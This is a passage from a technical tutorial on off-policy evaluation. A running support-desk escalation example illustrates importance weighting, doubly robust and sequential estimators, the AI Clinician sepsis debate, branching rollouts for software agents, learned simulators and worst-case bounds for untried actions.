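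Wang's slides present the SWITCH estimator, which uses weighting where the weights are small and a reward model where they are large. It therefore relies on the model where the log has the least data to check it. With the same threshold of 5, SWITCH would use the model for all 500 easy tickets. The estimate would be 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.30 = 0.78 with an accurate model and 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.30 = 0.62 with the model that ignores difficulty.

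Wang reports a proof, with Agarwal and Dudík, that no estimator can do better than plain weighting by more than a constant factor in the worst case when contexts vary enough and the rewards are known only to be bounded. The better methods in the table improve on plain weighting because the example has only two kinds of ticket. To get the same improvement with real text, an analyst has to assume that similar tickets have similar results.

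### Effective sample size

A quick check on the weights is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision. It is the square of the total weight divided by the total of the squared weights. For "always escalate" this is

1,000² / (50 × 10² + 400 × 1.25²) = 1,000,000 / 5,625 ≈ 178

The log has 1,000 tickets, but its effective sample size for this question is about 178, a ratio of 0.18. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a study by Meta researchers of how to evaluate systems that rank advertisements, uses this ratio to check the overlap between the policies. It treats a ratio near 1 as a sign of good overlap and a ratio far below 1 as a sign that a few records dominate the estimate.

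There is no universal cut-off, but an evaluator who sees a low value should look for the records responsible. In this log, they are the 50 easy tickets that the assistant escalated, not the hard tickets. Those 50 carry half of the total weight and 89% of the total squared weight.

The manager could then evaluate a smaller change, in which the assistant escalates every hard ticket and handles easy ones as it does now. The log supports this estimate much better, with an effective sample size of 889. The estimated success rate is 75.3%, compared with 78% for escalating everything, but the specialists would receive about 550 tickets instead of 1,000, so the manager might prefer the smaller change anyway.

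If the manager still wants to know how "always escalate" would perform, the evaluator should use self-normalised or doubly robust estimates, report the standard error, and collect more escalated easy tickets before anyone relies on the estimate. Doubling the escalation rate for easy tickets to 20% would send about 50 more of them to specialists over the next 1,000 tickets and raise the effective sample size to 320.

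More data of the same kind does not always improve an evaluation. In *When is Off-Policy Evaluation (Reward Modeling) Useful in Contextual Bandits?*, Sun, Chan and colleagues (2024) train several reward models on the same log to try to predict where an evaluation will fail. If the models' predictions differ, the log has too few relevant records and more of them would help. When the models all predict a nearly even chance of either outcome, the outcome is noisy given what the log contains, and recording more about each case would help more than recording more cases. The team developed the method with clinical guidelines in mind, such as the scoring rule for allocating donated livers, where it matters which groups of patients the old records provide little evidence about.

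The effective sample size has two limitations. It doesn't account for outcomes, so it doesn't reflect that specialists solve nearly all easy tickets, which makes those results less noisy than most. More seriously, it counts only records that exist. If the assistant had never escalated an easy ticket, the remaining 400 weights would all be equal and the effective sample size would rise to 400, even though the log would contain no data on escalating easy tickets, which is half of the question. An evaluator should therefore check support before using the effective sample size.

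Malmir and colleagues build a similar check into their procedure. For each candidate policy, they estimate the share of its choices that the logs hardly cover. When that share is too large for the old data to separate the candidates, their rule is to compare the candidates in a live randomised test.

### What to arrange before the decisions

Most of these difficulties are easier to prevent than to repair. For every ticket, the desk should save the context exactly as the assistant saw it, the actions that were available, the probability of each, the action chosen and the result. The list of available actions matters because "escalate" may not be an option at night, when no specialist is on duty. The desk should also record any human override, because the logged probability then no longer describes how the action was chosen.

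The assistant also has to choose some actions at random. If it always answers easy tickets, no later analysis can determine what escalating them would have done. The desk can restrict the randomness to tickets where either action is acceptable. For example, it might always escalate reports of a hacked account and choose randomly only for routine questions. This doesn't make the estimates any worse as long as every target policy also always escalates reports of a hacked account.

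Douglas and colleagues study how much to randomise, and where. They look for the logging policy that minimises the average squared error of plain weighting. The best policy depends on what the designer knows in advance.

| What the designer knows | Recommended logging policy |
|---|---|
| Neither the target policy nor the rewards | Choose uniformly at random |
| The target policy only | Run the target policy |
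| Both | Choose each action in proportion to π × √(expected reward) |

In one example, the better of two actions succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%. If the target policy picks the better action 90% of the time, the logging policy should pick it 96% of the time. If the target policy picks it 10% of the time, the logging policy should pick it 25% of the time. In both cases, this gives a more precise estimate of the target policy's value than running the target policy itself, and users get better results while the data is collected.

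Under their formula, the best way to evaluate a policy that always takes the same action in a given context is to run that policy. The desk would therefore learn most about "always escalate" by escalating every ticket, which it hoped to avoid. If the manager instead wants one log that can evaluate both "always escalate" and "always answer", the extension of their formula to several target policies has the assistant escalate 51% of easy tickets and 55% of hard ones. That would cut the standard error of plain weighting for "always escalate" from 0.068 to 0.030. Flipping a fair coin for every ticket gives 0.031, so the extension adds too little to justify the extra work when there are two actions.

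A logging policy that favours promising actions is far more useful when there are thousands of actions to choose from. In one simulation, with 10,000 possible recommendations and a target policy that uses the best ten, 1,000 records from such a logging policy gave the same accuracy as 100,000 records from uniform choice. The researchers advise firms that cannot install an optimal policy to be "soft-greedy", which means favouring actions with high predicted rewards without always taking the top one. A simple version chooses at random among the k actions with the highest predicted rewards, with k close to the number that the target policy is likely to use. Because predicted rewards are noisy, the researchers also recommend moving each prediction towards the average for its context, and moving it further when the predictions are noisier.

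These recommendations rest on theory and simulation, and the square-root rule is specific to plain weighting. Under plain weighting, a reward of 0 contributes nothing to the estimate, so the rule favours actions that often succeed. If the desk scored failures as 1 and successes as 0, the same formula would have the assistant escalate 39% of easy tickets and 45% of hard ones, even though the tickets were the same. An evaluator who plans to use self-normalised or doubly robust estimates can still follow the general advice to collect data where the target policies will act, but has less reason to follow the exact proportions.

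### When nobody recorded the probabilities

Many logs record contexts, actions and results but not propensities. The simplest solution is to estimate the propensities from the log. In the ticket table, the assistant escalated 50 of 500 easy tickets and 400 of 500 hard ones, so the estimated propensities for escalation are 0.1 and 0.8. With richer contexts, the analyst fits a model that predicts the probability of each action from the context.

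Girard and colleagues used four large sets of records from tutoring software, the largest covering 100,000 students. They placed students and exercises on a single scale of proficiency and difficulty, and estimated for each round of practice how the difficulty of the assigned exercise depended on the student's proficiency. This pattern may reflect the students' own choices as well as the software's rule. They then computed several estimates for each new policy and treated agreement among these estimates as a sign of reliability.

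Agreement among the estimates is a useful but limited check, because most of them share the same fitted propensities and would be wrong together if those were wrong. The study also estimates each student's proficiency from the complete record, including the answer under evaluation and all later ones. Those answers were not available when the software chose the exercise, so the estimated context already contains some information about the outcome.

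In large advertising systems, auctions, filters and business rules all affect which advertisement a user sees, so there may be no well-defined propensity to estimate. Malmir and colleagues avoid estimating propensities by comparing whole sets of decisions. They run each candidate policy on the logged contexts to see what it would have shown, mix those choices with the real ones, and train a classifier to predict which policy each choice came from.

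We can see why this works in the ticket log. Running "always escalate" on the old tickets produces 500 escalated easy tickets, while the real log contains 50. A good classifier therefore gives odds of 500 to 50, or 10, that an escalated easy ticket came from the new policy. This is the same weight that inverse propensity weighting would use. For hard tickets, the odds are 500 to 400, or 1.25.

Malmir and colleagues cap these ratios and use them to weight the training of a single reward model toward choices the candidate policies would make. They report that this picked better policies than an unweighted reward model, both in a simulator and on production traffic, and that the simulated gains were largest where the candidates overlapped least with the log. In production, the version with a doubly robust correction identified the best candidate most often. These results come from one company's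 systems, and the weights are only as accurate as the classifier's probabilities. Neither a classifier nor a fitted propensity can correct for hidden confounding, because both are estimated only from what the log contains.

### Estimating how another model's answers would fare

Developers of language models face the same problem when they have human judgements of one model's answers and want to know how people would judge another's. Bhargava and colleagues treat the prompt as the context and a short list of answers as the action. The logging model produces the list, and a person reorders it by preference. The reward is 1 if the model's first answer is also the person's favourite. To evaluate a different model, they weight each list by the new model's probability of producing it divided by the logging model's probability.

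With seven possible answers, there are 5,040 ways to order a full list, so the probability of any one order can be tiny and the weights can become extreme. The study's main improvement is to assume that a person's favourite depends on which answers are in the list, not on their order. The weights can then be calculated from the probabilities of sets of answers instead of ordered lists. When the list contains every possible answer, there is only one possible set, so all the weights equal 1.

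They tested this on 500 prompts from Nectar, a public dataset with seven answers per prompt from popular models. They used the language model Phi3 as the logging policy and evaluated mixtures that moved step by step towards another model, Llama3. Weighting by sets gave the smallest errors for lists of more than two answers, and plain weighting was the worst method at every length. The reward model did well for pairs because the two best answers were usually so close that predicting 0.5 was nearly right.

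The experiment is easier than the problem developers face. Phi3 and Llama3 only assigned probabilities to seven existing answers, so the experiment did not require judging anything new that Llama3 might write. The reward measures only whether a model ranks its own answers as people would, so a model scores 0.5 whether its two answers are equally good or equally bad.

Free text makes weighting much harder. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments a model writes one at a time. If a new model gave each token of an old 200-token answer a probability only 5% lower than the old model did, the answer's weight would be 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Companies that offer models only through an online service often do not reveal these probabilities.

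In *OTROPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) replace the probabilities with a measure of similarity. They start with a small set of the old model's answers that people have scored and a larger set of the new model's answers that nobody has scored. An AI judge scores both sets. The estimate is the judge's average score for the new answers plus a correction for its mistakes on the old ones, as in a doubly robust estimate. Software turns every prompt and answer into a point in space, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The method matches each new answer to the nearest old one and weights each old answer by the share of new answers matched to it.

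Suppose the judge gives the new model an average score of 0.80, and people score long answers 0.10 lower than the judge does but agree with it on short ones. Suppose also that 20% of the old answers are long, compared with 70% of the new ones. An unweighted correction would subtract 0.02. If the matching captures the difference in length, the weighted correction subtracts 0.07, which gives an estimate of 0.73.

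In a simulation with 1,000 scored records and little overlap between the old and new distributions, Xiang and colleagues found that most probability ratios were close to zero, so the usual doubly robust correction almost vanished. Their method had the lowest error, and they report that it also outperformed the alternatives on real evaluation tasks. It doesn't need the distributions to overlap. It assumes instead that the judge makes similar mistakes on similar texts, which may not hold where small differences matter. For example, two answers to a billing question can be almost identical except for the amount of the refund, and a judge may be right about one and wrong about the other.

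Hidden confounding is also a problem when the records come from ordinary use, because people choose which model to ask. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and then rates its summaries highly. Differences in average ratings between models would therefore partly reflect differences between their readers. Their solution relies on an option the support desk lacks, which is to run the untried model on the old prompt and see what it would have written. The only thing missing is then how people would have rated it.

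Jin and Syrgkanis use a small experiment that assigns models to users at random to measure how users on average rate a given answer to a given prompt. They then apply those ratings to the newly generated answers to get each model's value. They prove that these two sources are enough if the experiment covers the kinds of answers the models produce and draws on the right mix of prompts. The large log of ordinary use can make the estimate more precise, but it cannot establish the comparison between models. They tried six ways of using the log, and none was best in every setting. The proof also requires that a user's unrecorded traits affect the answer only through the prompt and the choice of model. This is plausible for a single exchange but generally fails in a conversation, where the user's reaction to one answer affects the next answer.

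## Evaluating a different path through a sequence of actions

Handling a ticket usually takes more than one decision. The assistant might ask for an invoice number, look up the account, issue a refund and close the ticket, and each choice affects what it faces next. If it had looked up the account first, it might have found a duplicate charge and never asked the customer for anything. The customer would then not have sent that reply, and the assistant would not have done anything in response to it.

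An evaluator can't judge a new policy by checking what it would do at each step of old transcripts. By the fifth step, a transcript describes a situation that the old policy created, and the new policy might never have reached it. The evaluator has to extend the one-step methods for logged decisions so that they correct for the whole path.

### Weighting whole trajectories

A trajectory is the record of one case from start to finish, with a state, an action and a reward at each step. The state sₜ is whatever the assistant can see at step t, including the conversation so far. The probability of a trajectory is a product of two kinds of factor: the assistant's probability of choosing each action, and the probability of each response from the customer or the software. Switching policies changes only the assistant's probabilities. If we divide a trajectory's probability under the target policy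 by its probability under the logging policy, the responses cancel and this weight remains:

w = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T, where ρₜ = π(aₜ|sₜ) / μ(aₜ|sₜ)

Multiplying each trajectory's total reward by its weight and averaging over the log gives an unbiased estimate of the target policy's value. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) applies this formula to patients in intensive care. The formula requires no model of how patients or customers respond, but the assumptions of one-step weighting, including correct propensities, support and no hidden confounding, must hold at every step.

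In the examples so far, the assistant dropped a hard ticket when its answer failed. Suppose instead that it escalated 20 of the 60 failures and closed the other 40, and that specialists solved 10 of the 20. The manager wants to know what share of the 500 hard tickets would be solved if the assistant answered all of them first and escalated every failure. The assistant answered one hard ticket in five, so each ticket that the first answer solved has a weight of 5. It escalated one failure in three, so each ticket that a specialist solved after a failed answer has a weight of 5 × 3 = 15. The estimate is (40 × 5 + 10 × 15) / 500 = 0.70. Its standard error is about 0.11, so this log isn't enough to show that the new policy beats escalating at once, which solves 60%.

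Per-decision weighting is more economical. It multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to the step at which the reward arrived:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ (ρᵢ₁ × … × ρᵢₜ) × rᵢₜ

Gottesman and colleagues credit per-decision weighting to a 2000 paper by Precup, Sutton and Singh. It weights each reward without the ratios of later actions, which can't affect that reward. Those ratios average out to 1, so including them only adds noise. Suppose the desk also awards 0.1 points for a prompt first answer, and all 60 failed answers were prompt. Per-decision weighting counts all 60 with a weight of 5, which adds 30 points to the total. Trajectory weighting counts only the 20 that the assistant later escalated, with a weight of 15, and also adds 30. But if the assistant had happened to escalate 25 of them, trajectory weighting would have added 37.5, even though the number of prompt answers was the same.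 When the only reward comes at the end, as with a patient's survival, per-decision weighting has no such advantage.

### Adding a model of what comes next

Jiang and Li extended doubly robust estimation to sequences in 2016. Their method needs a model Q̂(s, a), which predicts the total reward from taking action a in state s and following the target policy after that. V̂(s) is the average of these predictions over the actions the target policy would choose. The calculation starts at the last step and works backwards, with D set to zero after the end:

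Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ × [rₜ + Dₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

This applies the one-step correction at every step. Suppose the model correctly predicts that answering first and escalating failures solves 0.7 of hard tickets, and that escalating after a failure solves 0.5. For a ticket that a specialist solved after a failed answer, the later step gives 0.5 + 3 × (1 − 0.5) = 2, and the first step gives 0.7 + 5 × (0 + 2 − 0.7) = 7.2. The same calculation applies to the other tickets.

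| What happened to the hard ticket | Tickets | Trajectory weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated at once | 400 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Answered and solved | 40 | 5 | 2.2 |
| Answered, failed, closed | 40 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Answered, failed, escalated, solved | 10 | 15 | 7.2 |
| Answered, failed, escalated, not solved | 10 | 0 | −7.8 |
| Average | 500 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The average is the same, but the standard error falls from 0.11 to about 0.07. As in the one-step case, the estimate is unbiased if either the propensities or the model is right. But the ratios still multiply along the path, so over a long sequence small model errors and random variation can receive enormous weights.

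Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the ratios. It fits a model to the last step, uses that model's predictions as the value of everything after the second-to-last step, fits a model to that step, and continues back to the start. Here, escalation after a failed answer has an estimated value of 0.5, based on the 20 failures that were escalated. Each of the 60 failed answers then counts as 0.5, including the 40 that the assistant closed, and each successful answer counts as 1. The average over the 100 answered tickets is again 0.70, and the standard error is again about 0.07 because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 20 escalated failures.

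This approach relies more heavily on the model. The state has to contain everything from the history that affects what happens next, and the model has to be accurate for the target policy's actions, including those that are rare in the log. An error at a late step also enters the data used to fit every earlier step.

### What a long sequence costs

Suppose a ticket takes 50 steps, and at each one the logging policy takes the target policy's action with probability 0.9. Only about 1 record in 194 follows the target path throughout, because 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.0052. Each of those records gets a weight of 194, and the desk would need about 19,400 tickets to collect 100 of them. If the probability of agreement at each step were 0.99, 61% of the records would match. If it were 0.8, about 1 in 70,000 would.

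In medical data, the products used as importance weights can range so widely that researchers cap them at both ends. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) limits each patient's importance weight to between 10⁻³⁰ and 10¹⁰.

An evaluator can avoid most of this by evaluating a smaller change. If the target policy differs from the logging policy at only one step, every later ratio is 1. For the hard tickets, evaluating "answer first, then follow the usual practice" gives each of the 100 answered tickets a weight of 5. The estimate is (50 × 5) / 500 = 0.50, with a standard error of 0.07 instead of 0.11. Ticket length no longer affects the weights, but the estimate now reflects the assistant's habit of closing two out of every three failures.

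### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes organs to fail. Doctors treat it with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each to give. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used hospital records to train a system that recommends doses of both every four hours. They scored a patient's survival as 100 and death as −100.

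They developed the system on 17,083 admissions from one hospital, using a fifth of the data to choose the best of 500 candidate models, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. Using self-normalised trajectory weights, they estimated a median value of 56.9 for the clinicians' treatment and 84.5 for the AI policy. The AI policy would have given less fluid than the clinicians did, and would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the clinicians.

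Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, found that in the published results for most of the 500 models, a policy of giving no drugs also had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' treatment. They attributed this to the weights. When a very sick patient dies despite aggressive treatment, the death counts fully against the clinicians. That record gets almost no weight in the estimate for a policy that would have treated the patient differently, so the death barely lowers the policy's estimated value, even without evidence that the policy would have done better.

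Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the no-drug estimate is based on the healthiest patients, but denied that the AI policy benefited in the same way, since it gives more vasopressors than clinicians do. They had also restricted the policy to treatments that clinicians used fairly often. In 513 of the 750 patient states, clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time.

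The reply answers the criticism that the system just learned to do nothing, but it does not establish that the patients who received large weights were typical. Also, 5% is a low threshold for a sequence. Even if clinicians had followed the recommendation half the time, only about 1 patient in 8,192 would have matched it for 13 steps in a row.

Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski, Celi and Aldo Faisal, had already measured this problem. They trained a similar policy on sepsis records and tried to evaluate it on 3,855 other patients. On average, only 25 of those patients had a weight above zero, and their stays were unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for all patients. A policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment did little better, with 167 usable patients. Under weighted per-decision estimates, never treating anyone appeared to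 be the best policy.

The other main evidence for the AI Clinician was that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to its recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues found nearly the same pattern when they replaced a learned policy's recommendations with random doses or no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so survivors' doses will appear to match those of any policy that recommends mostly small doses.

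So the gap between 56.9 and 84.5 is weak evidence that the AI policy would save lives, and the policy's creators said it needed prospective trials. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) leaves out off-policy estimates, partly because a policy of withholding treatment can score so well on them.

Newer work has the same problem. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) compares several policies on 500 patients held out of training. The best policy combines a language model that proposes treatments like those clinicians give with a learned rule for choosing among them. Its estimated value was higher than the clinicians' under both the doubly robust method and fitted Q-evaluation, with a doubly robust difference of 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). But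 the effective sample size was low for every policy that departed from what clinicians usually did, and a policy of random treatment had a negative value under the doubly robust method and a positive one under fitted Q-evaluation. Agreement between the methods on the best policy is more reassuring than a single estimate, but their conflicting results for random treatment mean that the favourable result still needs a trial.

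### Going back and trying the other action

Software agents have an advantage over patients, because an engineer can often save the agent's surroundings and restore them later. A branching rollout uses this to test an untried action directly. A rollout is one run of the agent from some starting point to the end. For the support assistant, in a test version of the desk, the procedure would be:

1. Restore the state just before the decision, including the conversation, the assistant's memory, the customer's account and anything the assistant's tools have changed.
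2. Change the action and nothing else.
3. Let the case continue under a policy chosen in advance.
4. Repeat from the same state, because the assistant and the customer may respond differently each time.
5. Run the same number of control forks, which start from the same state but keep the original action.

The estimated effect is the average result of the changed runs minus the average result of the control forks.

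Failing to restore part of the state can invalidate the comparison. For example, if the first run issued a refund and the reset leaves it in place, the second assistant gets an easier ticket. In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) save the conversation, the agent's state, the tools' state, the simulated user's context and the random seed before every user turn. Another way to restore the state is to start with a fresh copy of the environment and repeat the recorded actions up to the fork.

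The changed runs and the control forks also need the same policy for the remaining steps. If a better assistant takes over only after the changed action, the comparison will mix the effect of the action with the effect of the new assistant.

Evaluators usually reconsider an action because it ended badly, so comparing the new runs with the original outcome instead of with controls can make the alternative look better than it is. Suppose answering and escalating would each solve a certain ticket half of the time, and the recorded answer failed. Ten runs with escalation would solve it about five times, which looks like a clear improvement on the record, but ten control forks would also solve it about five times.

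Reliable comparisons need many runs. Suppose the original action succeeds 50% of the time and the alternative 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384

runs per arm, or roughly 400. With 100 per arm, the chance of detecting it is only about 30%. Testing one alternative at each of 50 steps, with 400 changed runs and 400 controls each time, would take 40,000 runs.

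In *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, Cha, Weon and Kang (2026) try to reduce the amount of replay needed by predicting which steps are worth re-running. They trained a model on the results of past replays, using features of the record such as how messages passed between agents. On kinds of record excluded from training, the model's five picks per record included 93% of the events that full replay ranked highest, compared with 73% for a simpler scoring rule. Their replays were deterministic, so these figures don't show how well the method works when the same action can succeed one time and fail the next.

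Some tasks need far fewer runs because a program can check the result immediately and no customer has to react, which leaves little random variation to average out. *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) tests up to four edited versions of a failed action, each from a copy or reset of the same state. For example, if a database query for people aged at least 18 wrongly selects only those over 18, the system can correct the condition, rerun the query and compare the results.

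Branching can also reveal effects that judging a step in isolation would miss. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) studied an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia several times. They deleted each document the agent read, one at a time, and re-ran the search from that point. One question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. An early passage named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party, so it was useless to a reader who saw only that passage and the question. Without that passage, the agent never learned whose party to look up.

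Across 23,322 such tests, a document's usefulness on its own had almost no correlation with its effect on the search (−0.026). About 36% of the documents looked useless alone but appeared to help the agent. Some of this apparent help may be noise, because any net worsening after the deletion counted as help, and a language model can give different answers even at settings meant to prevent it. Still, the median deletion didn't change the answer, the quality of the next search, or the number of steps, so many of the re-runs must have been fairly stable.

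### The Replay Gap

To save money, developers can let a cheap model handle some of an agent's steps and a stronger model handle the rest. They often test such arrangements using logs of what each model did when working alone. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) tests how inaccurate this method is when a model takes over in the middle of a task.

The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems in which an agent has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. The two models were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, which are small by current standards. Each run started with one model and had a limit of 50 steps. Gonuguntla then created forks 30% and 70% of the way through the run by repeating the earlier commands in a fresh copy of the environment. At each fork, one branch switched to the other model and a control branch kept the same one. The study included about 900 rollouts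 across six sets of 30 tasks, with three sets starting from each model.

The restoration worked almost perfectly. Of 11,702 repeated commands, all but one returned the same success or error code as before. What happened after the fork was much less stable. This table gives the share of the original run's remaining steps that came before the first different command, which are the steps where the log still described the right situation:

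| Model before and after the swap | Early control | Early swap | Late control | Late swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large | 27% | 3% | 63% | 34% |
| Large to small | 74% | 8% | 86% | 39% |

After an early swap, 92 to 97% of the logged steps described situations that never arose. In about three-quarters of early swaps, even the first command differed from the logged one.

Without the control columns, an evaluator would have blamed the swap for all of the small model's changes. Gonuguntla ran both models at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most probable next word and which people often treat as deterministic. Even so, more than 90% of the small model's control forks departed from the original run, compared with about half of the large model's. Gonuguntla attributes the difference to how the software compressed and ran each model. The comparison is cleaner for the large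 model, where 74% of steps survived an early control fork and 8% survived an early swap.

These figures probably overstate how much the work changed, because the comparison uses the exact text of each command, so two commands that read the same file in different ways count as different. A stronger test is whether the outcome changed. Five swaps changed whether the agent solved the task, and none of the 359 control forks did. Three of the five were swaps to the larger model that turned a failure into a success, and two were swaps to the smaller model that did the reverse.

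Gonuguntla also checked whether the result of a swap could be predicted from logs. The prediction was the new model's result on the same task when it worked alone. This was right for 97 to 100% of swaps, but nearly every run failed, so always predicting failure would have scored about as well. The useful cases are the five in which either the predicted or the real result was a success, and the log-based prediction was wrong in all of them. It missed the three rescues and predicted two successes that didn't happen. Always predicting failure would have been right about two of the five. The log-based prediction was also right about the two swaps that turned a success into a failure, which are not among the five.

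Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate. The models solved only 0 to 3% of the tasks on their own, and the study used one agent program and one family of models. Gonuguntla says the study does not show whether logs would rank competing arrangements wrongly, and that the next step is to measure this with more capable models. The study's evidence that the logged situations stop applying is much stronger than its evidence about outcomes.

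The study also changed more than one action, because a different model made every decision after a swap. Even a perfect copy of the first few steps would eventually have led to different commands. If the original model had resumed after a single changed action, the run might have returned to its old course. The control forks suggest that it often wouldn't have, at least with the small model, whose runs diverged even when nothing was changed.

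Gonuguntla notes that weighting the logs is not an easy alternative, because the runs are long and the actions are free text. A modest set of branching rollouts is still useful, because it can show whether an estimate that takes less compute is accurate before anyone relies on it.

### When nobody can restore the state

An evaluator can reset a database but can't return a customer to the state they were in before reading a wrong answer. Nor can an evaluator rerun a morning of trading after a large sale has moved the price and other traders have reacted. Some other actions, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person or giving a patient a drug, also have effects that no reset can undo. Pu and colleagues point out that even testing an alternative in a live system can change the state that the evaluator needs for the comparison.

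One substitute is a learned simulator, a model fitted to past records that predicts the next state from the current state and action. An evaluator can return to any point, try any action and repeat the trial any number of times, without importance weights or risk to people. Unlike fitted Q-evaluation, the simulator also produces complete simulated cases, which a doctor or support manager can check for implausible events.

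A simulator can reproduce past outcomes very well and still be wrong about a new policy. Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patients under the clinicians' own policy and got a mortality rate of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the real data. This is a good check of the simulator in the situations clinicians tend to create, but a much weaker check of what would happen if they gave vasopressors almost twice as often, because the records contain less evidence about patients treated that way.

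Errors also accumulate. If a simulator has a 2% chance at each step of moving to a state that could not really have followed, 64% of its 50-step runs will contain at least one such step. A policy trained inside the simulator will also tend to favour actions whose benefits the simulator exaggerates. Under the learned model in Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis study, the best policy had an estimated value of about 70. Because they discounted later rewards, a policy under which every patient survived a stay of average length would score only about 50.

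*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2018) evaluates a mixed policy that follows the clinicians' treatment for the most and least severely ill patients and a learned policy for the rest. The study's simulator was less accurate for those two groups. Two weighting methods gave estimates of 12.1 and 12.8 for the mixed policy, well above the 9.90 that clinicians achieved in the data. The simulator gave estimates of 9.35 for the mixed policy and 9.36 for the clinicians' own policy. Staying close to familiar treatment was sensible, but the estimates leave it unclear whether the learned part helped.

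Simulating people introduces its own errors. Nakash and colleagues use a language model to play the customer, and they note that such customers tend to be too cooperative. In their airline tests, about 28% of the ordinary simulated messages failed to express what the customer was supposed to want. An assistant that does well with these customers might still handle an angry one badly. Their method also picks the customer replies that differ most from the original. This helps find failures, but it means the failure rate in the tests isn't an estimate of the rate in normal use.

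Some researchers train a policy in a simulator and evaluate it on real records. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) has a language model interact with simulated patients, then estimates the value of its treatment policy from real patients' records, because trying the policy on patients in intensive care is not feasible. This avoids evaluating the policy in the same simulator that trained it, but brings back the problem of small effective samples.

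The most informative way to test a simulator is to run a policy it wasn't fitted to. If the support desk changed its escalation rule in March, an analyst could fit the simulator to tickets from before March, run the new rule in it, and compare the result with what happened after the change. A close match would justify using the simulator to choose a few promising policies for a small randomised trial, as long as those policies differ from the old one no more than the March rule did.

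## Setting limits when the data cannot give one answer

The log cannot settle some comparisons, however many cases it contains. The desk may never have tried the action, the assistant may have chosen for reasons nobody recorded, or the question may concern a single ticket. An evaluator can still calculate the highest and lowest values the answer could take, and sometimes every value in that range leads to the same decision.

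### An action nobody tried

Suppose the assistant had escalated every hard ticket instead of four in five, and handled easy tickets as before. Specialists would have solved 300 of the 500 hard tickets, and the log would contain no hard ticket that the assistant answered. The manager asks what share of all tickets the assistant would solve under "always answer".

The log covers the easy half. Answering solves 90% of easy tickets, which contributes 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45. It has no information about answering hard tickets, but a success rate can't be below 0 or above 1, so the value of "always answer" lies between

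0.45 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45 and 0.45 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95

These are worst-case bounds, often called Manski bounds after the economist Charles Manski. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) gives the general method. The analyst splits the target policy's value into the part the log supports and the part it doesn't, estimates the first part by weighting, and bounds the second using the lowest and highest possible outcomes. The width of the range is the share of the target policy's choices that the log doesn't cover, multiplied by the difference between those two outcomes.

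A larger log of the same kind would not narrow this range. It would only make the 0.45 more precise, and its standard error is already about 0.007.

"Always escalate" still has an estimated value of 0.78, so "always answer" could be better or worse. The two would be equal if answering solved 66% of hard tickets. The evaluator should report this break-even rate along with the range, because the support staff may be able to judge whether 66% is realistic.

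Narrowing the range requires an assumption from outside the log. One kind is a monotonicity assumption, which holds that something changes in only one direction. For example, assuming that answering works no better on hard tickets than on easy ones lowers the top of the range to 0.90. A stronger assumption is that specialists solve every ticket that a direct answer would have solved. Answering could then solve at most 60% of hard tickets, and the value of "always answer" could be at most 0.75. That is below 0.78, so the manager would know which policy is better even though the range is still 30 points wide. But the stronger assumption could be false, since some customers may give up while they wait for a specialist.

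Khan and colleagues focus on smoothness, the assumption that similar cases have similar average outcomes. The analyst chooses a measure of distance between cases and a number L, and assumes that the average outcome changes by at most L per unit of distance. Each case the log covers then limits the average outcome of every case it doesn't cover, and the analyst keeps the tightest limits.

Suppose the desk scores difficulty from 0 to 10, tickets are spread evenly along the scale, and everything above 5 counts as hard. Among easy tickets, the success rate of answering falls steadily from 100% at difficulty 0 to 80% at difficulty 5, or 4 points per step. If an analyst assumes that the rate never changes by more than 10 points per step, then answering solves at least 70% of tickets at difficulty 6 and at least 60% at difficulty 7. The average success rate over all hard tickets is then between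 55% and 96%.

| Assumption about answering hard tickets | Value of "always answer" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.45 to 0.95 |
| It works no better than on easy tickets | 0.45 to 0.90 |
| Specialists solve every ticket it would solve | 0.45 to 0.75 |
| Success changes by at most 20 points per step | 0.61 to 0.94 |
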